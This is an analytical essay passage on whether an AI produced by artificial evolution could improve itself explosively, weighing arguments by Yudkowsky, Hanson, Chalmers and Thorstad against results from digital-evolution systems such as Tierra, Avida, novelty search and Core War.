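Yudkowsky distinguishes several levels of self-understanding in an AI. At the lowest, it can make its code run faster without changing what the code computes. At the next, it knows what a piece of code is for, so it can recognise when two different programs do the same job. Above that, it can connect a measure of usefulness, such as how quickly it recalls a concept, to a particular algorithm, so it can invent and test replacements. At the top, it can trace its own intelligence down to the source code and add a new process that works with the rest, though even then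 its inventions may be worse than what they replace.

The case for all this rests on a distinction between two kinds of growth. Yudkowsky calls a process weakly self-improving if the improver stays the same while its products build on one another. Natural selection did not become more effective as it produced cleverer apes, and human brains have barely changed while human knowledge has grown enormously. In a strongly self-improving process, the products make the improver better.

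Yudkowsky's later debate with the economist Robin Hanson, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), gives the simplest mathematical version of his argument. If a fixed improver adds m units of ability a year, the total after t years is y = mt. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the ability already reached, dy/dt = my, and ability grows from a starting level of 1 as y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky uses these equations to show why past growth may be a poor guide to future growth once the output feeds back into the improver. He doesn't think equations like these can describe a real AI.

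Feedback alone isn't enough for growth to take off, as his example of an optimizing compiler shows. The compiler makes other programs faster, and a programmer can run it on itself. Suppose this makes it 20 per cent faster, and the extra speed lets it find a further gain one-fifth as large, and so on. The total improvement goes from 20 to 24 to 24.8 per cent and never passes 25. For growth to take off, each improvement has to lead to at least one more of the same size.

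Yudkowsky argues that a seed AI of human ability could quickly improve itself. If people have built an AI and improved its code until it matches their own ability, the AI should be able to improve that code too. This argument is much weaker for an evolved AI. Its makers have shown that they can run a selection process, and the AI could presumably learn to run one too, but nobody has shown that they can design a mind like the one the process produced.

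### Where Yudkowsky parts from the argument

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) attacks the hope of building AI without understanding intelligence. The essay lists five such proposals, among them copying a brain neuron by neuron and filling a computer with common-sense facts. The last is to evolve an AI with an enormous amount of computing power. Yudkowsky grants that this would eventually succeed, though it might take a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets. (A commenter objected that he was underrating evolution, because recombination speeds it up by a factor that grows with the square root of the genome's length. Yudkowsky replied that his estimate came from the history of life on Earth and not from a calculation.)

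He complains that people who don't know how their AI works can't predict whether it will do good or harm, and that work without insight is slow and tedious. He compares them to alchemists, who memorised long lists of things to do with acid because they had no theory of chemistry.

All of this concerns whether the makers understand the system. Premise 2 also requires that the system not understand itself, and that this not change. A program might later work out its own design even if the people who evolved it don't understand it.

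In the debate, Yudkowsky expected something like what he called the major nightmare scenario, in which programmers without any deep theory create a mind duller than themselves but much faster. It improves itself through many low-quality changes until it is as able as a very intelligent human, then comes to understand intelligence and improves rapidly. He also described a capable mind that can't handle changes to itself and improves only as fast as its researchers push it, because it lacks "the insight into its own workings". The argument that an evolved AI could not quickly improve itself predicts this second outcome. Yudkowsky thought it less likely, though he couldn't rule it out, and said it would count against him to some degree if it happened. He did not think such a mind could get well beyond the human level without understanding itself.

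*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives a reason for this confidence. Natural selection produced humans without foresight or any model of the world, so improving a mind can't require either. It had to search through perhaps 10^30 to 10^40 organisms, but it never used the intelligence it had already produced. No *Homo erectus*, for example, chose which mutations to try next. An AI could use each gain immediately, so Yudkowsky suggests that even one at the level of *Homo erectus* might raise itself to the human level if it ran fast and had a special talent for programming. But he also takes seriously the possibility that mice would do no better than chance at modifying mice, in which case human researchers would have to do most of the work of improving the AI until it could do computer science.

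### The human brain as a test case

Humans are the only generally intelligent products of evolution we can study, and they seem at first to fit the argument well. They have done science for centuries and transformed almost everything around them without redesigning their brains. Yudkowsky pointed out in the debate that inventing science is not the same as rewriting one's neural circuitry. A person can remember a birthday party but can't watch the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, store it. People can't trace how the wiring of their neurons affects their performance, although they can examine what they know and how they reason.

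Yudkowsky's description of the brain mixes two possible explanations for this. He calls the brain undocumented "spaghetti code", which would make it hard to understand however good the instruments were. He also describes problems of access when he says that its owner can't modify it or swap its parts while it is running, and elsewhere that neurons have "no read-write ports".

Poor access also causes poor understanding. For most of the history of science, nobody could record the activity of a single neuron, let alone alter a chosen one. Even now, a neuroscientist can't record every neuron in a living brain, return the brain to yesterday's state or run it twice with one connection changed. An evolved program could do all of these things to itself. It could make an exact copy, alter one connection, give both versions the same test and delete the worse one, then repeat this thousands of times.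 Poor access therefore probably explains most of the human failure so far, so the human case is weak evidence about a program that can inspect and change itself.

One way to separate the two causes is to imagine a human brain scanned into a computer and run as software. Yudkowsky thought such an emulation would still be immensely harder to upgrade than an AI, because the brain was not designed to be upgraded. If so, understanding matters even when access is perfect. But copying alone would achieve a good deal. In a guest chapter of the debate, Carl Shulman describes emulated workers whose owners train one of them in a new skill and then copy it, while the more productive workers displace the rest. A workforce could improve very quickly this way without anyone understanding how the brains work, but only up to the best that existing brains can learn.

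Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, is the opposite case. It solved problems using rules of thumb, some of which could rewrite other rules, including the rewriting rules themselves. For example, it started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and changed it to investigate cases close to the extremes. Eurisko became champion of a war game about space fleets without having played a human before, but its self-improvement gradually stopped, even though Lenat helped by pruning its rules. Yudkowsky blames a lack of insight, since its changes were either blind or made by simple procedures. But Eurisko also had nothing like general intelligence, so its failure doesn't show whether it needed insight or general intelligence more.

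| | General intelligence | Can copy and edit itself | Understands its own workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Yes | Hardly at all | In part |
| Eurisko | No | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Seed AI (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evolved AI in the argument (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | No |

Neither real case in the table has the combination the argument is about, and that combination is odd. A mind that can do science and has complete access to its own workings is well placed to study them, and premise 4 gives no reason why it would learn nothing. Natural selection never rewarded animals for knowing which of their neurons to change, because no animal could have changed them. A programmer could reward this knowledge directly by giving candidates a higher score when they correctly predict the effects of edits to their own code. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for a newly evolved AI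 than for one that has had time to study itself.

### Hanson's doubts about insight

Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much anyone gains from understanding a mind. He replied to *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* that "some systems can just be a mass of details", and that the only way to master such a system is to master its details. He distinguishes a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that designers can add one at a time. In his view, AI research had produced many variations on a few architectures but had given none of them enough content. Lenat had come to a similar conclusion after Eurisko and spent the following decades building Cyc, a large store of common-sense knowledge.

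Hanson argued that one project could quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world only if there were a long series of powerful insights about architecture, each leading quickly to the next. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, and he thought even that would be nowhere near enough. He saw no sign that so many insights existed.

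Hanson's historical example is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team understood its tools extremely well and built them to help build better ones, but it never became radically productive and broke up after losing most of its funding. Hanson thinks this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of users and builders. Yudkowsky answered that a mouse helps with only a small part of the work of inventing its successor. Hanson then asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as "recursive", when every better tool makes further tools easier to build.

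If Hanson is right, an evolved AI's inability to understand itself is less of a disadvantage. It could improve as people do, by learning more and acquiring better tools, without changing its architecture. A seed AI would also gain less from understanding itself, and neither would be likely to improve explosively.

Yudkowsky's best evidence that architecture matters is the chimpanzee. Its brain is about a quarter the size of a human one and similar in gross anatomy, but no amount of teaching turns a chimpanzee into a scientist. This is a strong reply to the view that content is nearly everything. But it doesn't help the argument against evolved systems, because evolution improved the architecture between the common ancestor and humans without understanding it.

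### Building what nobody understands

People often make things that work without knowing why. Hanson noted in the debate that manufacturers often don't know how they achieve their quality, which is one reason their factories are hard to automate. In *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a 2012 discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, a reader objected that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that outperform the alternatives. The objection is much stronger now, because today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which Yudkowsky was emphatic in 2008 that he was not using, and their makers can't explain most of what happens inside them.

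This refutes the claim that understanding must come before building. Premise 3 is narrower, because it concerns only fast improvement. Understanding reduces the number of trials needed, which matters most when each trial is slow or expensive. In the 100-bit example, when one bit was still wrong, about one random copy in 270 was an improvement. Suppose the same odds apply to a program that makes random edits to itself. If each test takes a second, it finds an improvement every four or five minutes. If each test takes a day, it needs about nine months, unless it can test 270 copies at once. A program that understood itself well enough to make one edit in ten succeed would need only ten days, without the extra computers.

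An evolved AI might also get faster by renting more hardware. Yudkowsky thought this could be enough to make slow self-improvement fast, since every later change to the code would run on far more computing power. He did not expect extra hardware to help a program that was merely stupid.

A self-improving system has much more need to predict the effects of its changes if they must also be safe. A test can show that an edited program scores higher, but it may not reveal that the program now has different goals. Yudkowsky wanted a well-designed AI to prove that each change to itself would preserve what mattered, and he expected this requirement to make it considerably slower than less careful rivals. An evolved system that couldn't read its own code couldn't give such a proof, but it could still make the change.

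## The view that the evolutionary process can itself be improved

Even if an evolved system can't improve itself, its makers may be able to improve the process that produced it. They still have the algorithm, the computers and the tests, and they can change any of these and run the search again. Chalmers makes an argument of this kind for AI in general:

1. If people produce a human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method.
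2. If the method is extendible, people will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will produce an AI more intelligent than any human.
4. So a human-level AI will soon lead to one more intelligent than any human, unless something stops people from using the ability.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to make more intelligent systems. Steps 2 and 3 follow from this definition, so the argument depends on whether step 1 is true.

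Some ways of making intelligence are not extendible in Chalmers's sense, because improving the method would not produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it would not give parents more intelligent children. Once a brain emulation is accurate, more accuracy adds no intelligence, though Chalmers thinks emulation would still help people find an extendible method. He counts direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution as extendible. For evolution, he argues briefly that soon after evolving an AI, people will probably be able to improve the algorithm and run it for longer.

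The AI doesn't need to understand itself for this to work, because its makers are changing the evolutionary search rather than the system it produces. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objected that nobody could design a mind better than a human one without complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that artificial evolution can reach intelligence by a different route from the human one, so its users don't need to know how their own minds work.

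But a search can reach the human level and stall there, either because it is stuck at a local optimum or because every good candidate now gets the maximum score. Running more of the same search would then achieve nothing, so whether the method is extendible depends on what its makers can change.

### Speed, tests and mutation

Shortening each generation is the most predictable improvement. If every test takes half as long, the same search finishes in half the time. Faster chips help, and so does ending tests early for hopeless candidates. If half the candidates have clearly failed after a tenth of the test, dropping them then saves 45 per cent of the testing time.

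Better tests can matter far more. Giving credit for every correct bit of the 100-bit string, instead of only for the perfect string, shortened the search by a factor of about 2 × 10^27, a speedup no hardware could match. But the designer has to recognise partial success to write a better test, and that may be hard when the goal is something cleverer than the designer. It is easier in subjects where checking an answer takes less skill than finding it, such as mathematical proof.

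The best mutation rate changes during a run. Suppose the program flips each of the 100 bits with probability 1/10 instead of 1/100. At the start, with 50 bits wrong, the average gain per copy is about 1.2 bits instead of 0.34 (counting rejected copies as zero). When one wrong bit remains, only one copy in 340,000 fixes it without breaking another, compared with one in 270 at the lower rate. A designer could lower the rate on a schedule, but would need to know in advance how the search will go.

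Self-adaptation lets selection set the rate instead. For a network with n weights, each genotype carries one extra number, a step size σ. To make a child, the program first changes the step size and then uses the new value to change the weights:

σ′ = σ·e^(τz), and then wᵢ′ = wᵢ + σ′zᵢ for each weight wᵢ.

Here z and the zᵢ are separate random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and τ is a constant, often about 1/√n. With 100 weights, τ is about 0.1, so the step size σ typically changes by about 10 per cent per generation. Selection acts on σ only indirectly, through the weights. A child with a poor step size usually has poor weights and tends to leave no descendants, so the step sizes that remain are those that have recently produced good weights.

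Letting the mutation step size, σ, evolve tunes the search without anyone needing to understand the problem, but only for the short term. At a local optimum, the smallest mutations do the least damage, so selection favours ever smaller steps when a large one is needed to escape. The rule for changing σ also stays fixed, whereas some agents can edit their own improvement procedure.

### What a larger population buys

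Suppose a program generates N candidates at random and keeps the best, and that their quality follows a bell curve. The best candidate's expected quality is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average for 100 candidates, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.9 for a million. The first 100 candidates therefore raise the expected quality of the best more than the next 999,900 do. For large N, this expected value grows roughly as √(2 ln N), which is slower than a logarithm.

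Repeated rounds do much better because each starts from the previous round's winner. If the winner's offspring vary around it as widely as the first candidates varied around the average, a second round of 100 adds another 2.5 standard deviations. Two rounds, with 200 tests in total, then beat a single round of a million. Four rounds reach 10 standard deviations, which would take nearly 10^23 candidates in one round.

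Real searches gain less than this, because most changes to a good design make it worse and improvements become rarer as the design gets better. The comparison still shows why extra computers are a poor substitute for extra generations. Under these assumptions, going from 100 candidates per round to a million takes 10,000 times the hardware but makes progress less than twice as fast. Evolution strategies can make better use of parallel hardware, because they combine information from many perturbations instead of keeping only the best one.

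### How much selection can learn in a generation

Information theory gives a related limit. Picking out one item from k takes log₂ k yes-or-no answers, or bits. If selection keeps one offspring in k and the survivors' designs are not combined, each generation can add at most log₂ k bits to the design. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of parents who have 16 children, of whom 2 survive. Selection halves the number three times, so it supplies at most 3 bits.

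The search for the 100-bit string keeps one of two strings at each step, so it can gain at most one bit per test and needs at least 100 tests. It takes about ten times as many, mostly because few copies are improvements. For a design that needs a million specific bits, keeping one candidate in 100 gives at most 6.6 bits per generation, so the search needs at least 150,000 generations. Keeping one in a million gives at most 20 bits per generation, so the search still needs at least 50,000 generations.

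Recombination can break this limit, as David MacKay showed in a 1999 preprint, *Rate of information acquisition by a species subject to natural selection*. His model resembles the 100-bit example, with a genome of G bits and a fitness equal to the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies. The population gains up to about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but on the order of √G bits with recombination.

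*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) disputes this result but explains clearly where the √G comes from. In a large population of random genomes with G = 1,000,000, the average genome has 500,000 good bits, and the standard deviation is √G/2, or 500. Removing the worse half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 400 bits. Recombination then shuffles the survivors' bits, which restores most of the spread, so the next cull can raise the average by a similar amount.

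Without recombination, repeated culls can only narrow the population towards descendants of its best original member. In a population of a million, that member is 4.9 standard deviations above average, so the culls gain about 2,400 bits in total. After that, further progress depends on new mutations, and good mutations in different lineages compete instead of combining.

Worden objects that fitness in real organisms is nothing like a sum. A protein's function depends on how it folds, and the effect of one change to its sequence depends on the rest of the sequence. A chain of chemical reactions needs every enzyme to work, so he says fitness is at least a product. He defends his earlier limit of about log₂(N/2) bits per generation for parents with N offspring, with or without recombination. His example is a trait that needs 40 bits and evolves in ten stages, each giving a 2 per cent advantage.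 Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread through half the population, so the whole trait takes about 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation. He thinks MacKay's account would allow the trait to appear in a single generation.

That last inference is wrong, because the 400 new good bits in MacKay's model are scattered over a million positions, so any particular 40 positions gain about 0.016 of a bit between them. The point about products also proves less than Worden suggests. Selection that removes the worse half depends only on rank, and ranking genomes by a product of positive numbers gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of their logarithms. The serious difficulty is that a change may help one genome and harm another. This often happens in neural networks, for example when recombination produces a network with two units for one job and none for another. Evolution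 can therefore reach the √G rate only if the designer finds an encoding in which most improvements still help when combined.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit that doesn't assume additive fitness. They measure information by how far selection has shifted the probabilities of a population's possible states from what they would be without it. In one generation, this can rise by at most

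pNC,

where N is the population size, p is the number of selected parents per offspring, and C measures how unequal the candidates' chances of reproducing are. When the best one in k reproduce equally, C is log₂ k. If 100 candidates compete and the best 20 become parents, C is 2.3, and with two parents per offspring the limit is about 460 bits per generation.

Older results were much stricter because they assumed that evolution involves no chance. In the extreme case where selection spreads a variant to everyone in one generation, the benefit of N disappears and the gain is only C bits. Weak selection on many genes at once uses differences in fitness more efficiently. Hledík and colleagues note that in a genetic algorithm, harsh selection also reduces the long-term gain by removing variety. A designer who has been selecting too harshly could therefore get more from the method by selecting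 less harshly.

### Whether improvement would keep going

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers's argument on the grounds that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that "small finite extendibility is enough" to get from a human-level AI to a somewhat better one. To reach superintelligence, an AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, he relies on better systems inventing better methods, rather than on one method going all the way. The new methods include leaps to distant designs that a step-by-step search would never reach.

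That further argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can make a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, fifty steps multiply intelligence by 117. If the first gain is 10 per cent but each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, much as the self-optimising compiler levelled off. Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. In Chalmers's view, Turing's design abilities were only modestly greater than an average person's, but he could design a computer while an average person would design nothing of importance.

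In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) replies that one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that high growth would last. Thorstad adds that the example equates intelligence with design ability, though many people at least as intelligent as Turing could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms are right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little support.

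Thorstad also gives five reasons to doubt that AI could keep improving itself at an accelerating rate. First, such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Second, good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Third, a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm can be made faster and one-tenth can't, the whole can never run more than ten times faster. Fourth, growth runs into physical limits, such as the energy a chip can take without overheating. Fifth, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains.

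The last reason depends partly on the scale used for chess ratings. It is logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

The best reply to the remaining objections is that harder problems don't slow progress if the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of AI ability takes 50 per cent more work than the last but also doubles the work that AI systems do per year. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If each doubling took two and a half times as much work as the last, progress would slow.

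One of Thorstad's own examples suggests that the research needed for each improvement can grow quite slowly. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold. Each of the roughly 21 doublings therefore needed only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. The example concerns chips rather than intelligence, but twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher.

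This reply is weaker against bottlenecks, and testing candidates is an obvious one in artificial evolution. If testing takes 90 per cent of the time and nobody can shorten it, an AI that made everything else instantaneous would speed up the search by only 11 per cent. To do better, it would have to invent quicker or more informative tests, or find a way to need fewer. That is design work, which an evolved AI would not necessarily be good at.

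So an "extendible" method can be improved, but not necessarily quickly. Chalmers defines "soon after" as within decades, though he thinks "within years" would be reasonable. If evolving the first human-level AI took ten years, and a larger search with a better test produced a more intelligent one twenty years later, the method would still count as extendible. Its makers would have improved it at an ordinary engineering pace, without progress speeding up from one system to the next.

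## What selection has produced in digital worlds, and where it stalls

If improving an evolutionary search is ordinary engineering, it matters how far a search can go before somebody has to step in. Researchers have studied this since about 1990 in digital worlds, where programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for a computer's memory and processor time. In the simplest of these worlds, nobody scores the programs, and those that copy themselves fastest leave the most descendants.

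### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built one of the first such worlds, Tierra, and described it in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. Tierra starts with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, in a memory that holds about 60,000. The program finds its own beginning and end, reserves a free block of the same size, copies itself there, gives the copy its own processor, and then repeats the process. When the memory is 80 per cent full, the system starts deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that have made the most errors. Copying flips about one bit in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions.

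Almost any random change would break ordinary machine code, so Ray designed a language with only 32 instructions that tolerates mutation better. A jump goes to the nearest matching pattern of marker instructions, not to a numbered address, so it can still work after the code around it has changed.

A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. In the ancestor, the pattern that marks the start of the copying routine differs by one bit from the pattern that marks the end of the program. If the first changes into the second, the program measures its own length as 45 instructions, and its offspring lack the copying routine. These offspring can still reproduce by running a neighbour's routine, because programs can run code in each other's memory, although they can't overwrite it.

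Over about a billion executed instructions, Ray saw a series of such relationships evolve, none of which he had written into the system. Some programs became resistant to parasites, and then new parasites got past the resistance. Hyper-parasites then evolved, whose code captures a parasite's processor and makes it copy the hyper-parasite instead. After these had driven the parasites extinct, programs evolved that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours, followed by 27-instruction cheats that captured processors as they passed between the neighbours. Parasites also kept the population varied. When Ray put 20 sizes of program together with mutation switched off, 8 survived for 30 million instructions, but 15 survived when he added a parasite.

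When Ray set the system to favour small programs, they evolved to copy themselves much more efficiently. The ancestor took 839 processor steps to copy itself, while a descendant with only 22 instructions took 146. But in every run the programs eventually stopped shrinking, however long the run continued. When Ray repeated the experiment with different seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, some runs stopped at 22 instructions and others at 27 or 30, so at least some of them were stuck at a local optimum.

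One much longer run, of 15 billion instructions, produced a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, a technique programmers call loop unrolling. Ray considered this a gain in complexity because the code had become more intricate while shrinking from 80 instructions to 36.

He hoped that Tierra would eventually produce something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms early in the history of animals. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, looked for signs of growing complexity by estimating how many different programs behave in the same way. If ω programs of length ℓ share a behaviour, its complexity, measured in instructions, is

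ℓ − log₃₂ ω.

An 80-instruction program in which 20 instructions could be anything has a complexity of 60, so useless code doesn't count. Standish sorted the programs from a run of 6 billion instructions into 26 types by how they interacted in pairs. Programs of up to 526 instructions evolved, but none of the 26 types was more complex than the ancestor, which had a complexity of 70. One type with 397 instructions had a complexity of 34.

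Standish reports the usual explanation, that the programs soon exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* describes a later experiment that didn't find open-ended growth either. The paper suggests measuring the complexity of the whole ecosystem, because individual organisms on Earth also changed little in complexity during the first two billion years of life.

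### Programs that begin copying by chance

Tierra needs a hand-written ancestor, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) starts with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in a tiny programming language, and nearly all the others do nothing. In each round, the computer joins the strings in random pairs, runs each pair as a single program that can overwrite itself, and separates the two halves again. The computer doesn't score the strings, yet in 40 per cent of runs self-copying strings took over the population within 16,000 rounds.

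Self-copying strings took over about as often with random mutation switched off. They took over within the first 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so lucky starting strings could not explain most takeovers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying arises mainly because strings rewrite themselves and each other.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) give good reason to doubt that this rewriting is an especially effective search. In *BFF*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the first study, they tested each string directly for self-copying instead of waiting for a takeover, and compared the original system with generating random strings.

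| Method | Average number of strings tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Strings rewriting each other | 5,000,000 |
| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random strings, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 grouped with the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it is the distance from the start of one string to the start of its partner. Choosing such a mixture requires knowing the language, but even the simpler rule of making half the bytes instructions works about ten times as fast as the original system. A self-copier still needs interaction to spread, but interaction isn't a particularly good way to find one.

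The length of the shortest self-copier seems to matter more. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried two versions of a language with only one instruction. The shortest self-copiers they could write by hand were 60 bytes long in one version and 25 in the other. No self-copier appeared in billions of executions. A particular string of 25 bytes comes up about once in 10^60 random tries.

After self-copying programs take over, their further evolution has so far been modest. In a simulation of a real processor, the Z80, the first self-copiers moved data a little at a time. Later ones copied better by using an instruction that copies a whole block, and they replaced the earlier ones. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much complexity can arise in such systems.

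### Avida and the value of partial success

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993. It resembles Tierra, but programs can earn extra processor time by doing calculations that the experimenter chooses. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Avida has become the most widely used digital system for studying evolution.

Avida's best-known experiment, reported by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), tested whether random mutation and selection could produce a function that needs many instructions working together. The function, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logical operation, "nand", which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five nands, along with instructions that move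 the data around. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write for it had 19 instructions.

Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, which could copy themselves but do nothing else useful. Programs earned extra processor time by performing any of nine logical functions. The two simplest doubled a program's supply, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU, the hardest, multiplied it by 32. Each run lasted almost 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. Lenski and colleagues then repeated the experiment with some of the simpler rewards removed.

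| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

Populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it, even though they tested more programs than populations rewarded for every function. They tested about 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million, because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. This is the same needle-in-a-haystack problem that arises with bit strings, here with self-copying programs. No particular simpler function had to be rewarded, though. At least one population in ten evolved EQU whichever one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded.

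Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line of descent. EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change, in a program of 60 instructions. It depended on 35 of those instructions, since replacing any one of them with a blank destroyed the function. Of the 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions that the program could perform. So most of the code for EQU had evolved through selection for other functions, and one last mutation completed it.

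*The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* anticipates the complaint that its experiment "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps, and replies that evolutionary theory requires such steps. That is a good answer for biology, but someone who wants to evolve an AI has the practical problem of supplying those steps. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* repeats a related criticism, that Avida's programs don't interact directly and need tasks set from outside to keep evolution from stagnating.

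Parasites can supply some of the missing selection pressure. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Avida hosts use logical functions to take in resources. A parasite infects a host by performing a function that the host uses, then takes part of the host's processor time. Hosts can escape by switching to functions that the parasite can't perform, so selection favors harder functions even though they earn no larger reward. But the experimenters chose all the functions, and there were only nine.

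### Running evolution again

A computer calculates its "random" numbers from a seed, so a program restarted with the same seed normally repeats a run exactly, unless its results depend on timing. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave up exact repeatability in some experiments by letting several processes write to the same memory at once. When runs are repeatable, an experimenter can save any ancestor, restart evolution from it with a new seed, or remove one mutation and see what changes.

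Lenski and colleagues used the last of these. In the line they followed, a mutation just before EQU appeared had destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When they undid that mutation in the first program with EQU, EQU disappeared too, so the harmful mutation had been necessary, not just outweighed by the next one. The same was true in two more of the 23 populations that evolved EQU.

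Outcomes depended a great deal on chance. The 50 populations with all nine rewards started from the same ancestor and differed only in their random seeds, yet fewer than half evolved EQU. Those that did took between 51 and 721 genetic changes to do so.

Repeating a run from different points along a lineage can show when a trait's chance of evolving changed. Suppose a trait evolves in 5 of 50 replays started from one ancestor, and in 30 of 50 started from its immediate descendant. The mutation between them has raised the trait's chance of evolving from about 10 to about 60 per cent. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) used this method in Avida to study associative learning, the ability to learn that one thing goes with another, and found individual mutations that sharply increased its chance of evolving. Such mutations can look unimportant when they arise, and researchers have identified them only afterwards,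 by running many replays.

Designers have an advantage over nature because they can save a result and start every later run from it. If some step towards intelligence needs a one-in-a-million accident, that accident has to happen only once. Designers still have to run the search until it first succeeds, and the replays suggest that they may not recognise a promising ancestor until much later.

### When the score points the wrong way

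A search is deceptive when the route to the goal passes through candidates that score worse than those already found. Avida's lineages got past one harmful mutation because a useful one followed immediately. If several harmful mutations have to come first, selection will usually remove the lineage before the useful one appears.

Novelty search, a method proposed by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, leaves the goal out of the score. It rewards a candidate for behaving unlike anything seen before. The score is the average distance to its k nearest neighbours in a record of behaviours,

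ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μₖ are the most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier ones. In a 2011 experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze with tempting dead ends, comparing robots by where they ended up. When they selected robots that finished near the exit, 3 of 40 runs solved the maze. When they selected robots that finished somewhere new, 39 of 40 did.

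The walls contributed to this result because an enclosed maze has a limited number of places where a robot can finish, and the exit is one of them. In an open field, a robot could keep reaching new places forever without coming near the goal. The problem is much worse for general-purpose programs, which can do endless new and useless things.

MAP-Elites still scores candidates, but each competes only with others that have similar traits. The designer chooses a few traits, such as a robot's speed and height, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far for one combination of traits. The program picks a candidate from the grid at random, mutates it, tests the result and finds the cell it belongs in. If that cell is empty or its occupant scores worse, the new candidate goes in. A poor design can therefore survive long enough to become the ancestor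 of a good one in another cell. But the designer fixes the traits and the number of cells in advance, so once the grid is full, the search can only improve the candidates in it.

Clune's POET avoids that limit by changing the obstacle courses as well as the robots. Some of its robots crossed courses that the same training method could not solve when applied to those courses alone. POET had only a few kinds of obstacle, so its supply of new challenges eventually dwindled. Enhanced POET, a 2020 successor, generated more varied terrain and kept producing new challenges for longer.

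### An arms race in Core War

Improving opponents can also keep a task changing. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The warriors share one memory, where they can overwrite each other's code, and each tries to be the last one running. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

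In each round, MAP-Elites uses a language model to mutate warriors and searches for one that does well against the champions of all earlier rounds. It sorts the warriors into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they use. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, so that all candidates competed for one place, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

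The first experiment ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96 per cent of these opponents, but each one alone beat or tied with only 28 per cent on average.

Running more rounds produced better all-round warriors. One warrior from these experiments beat 80 per cent of the human-written opponents. Making each new warrior face earlier champions, rather than only the latest one, also reduced circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by 77 per cent.

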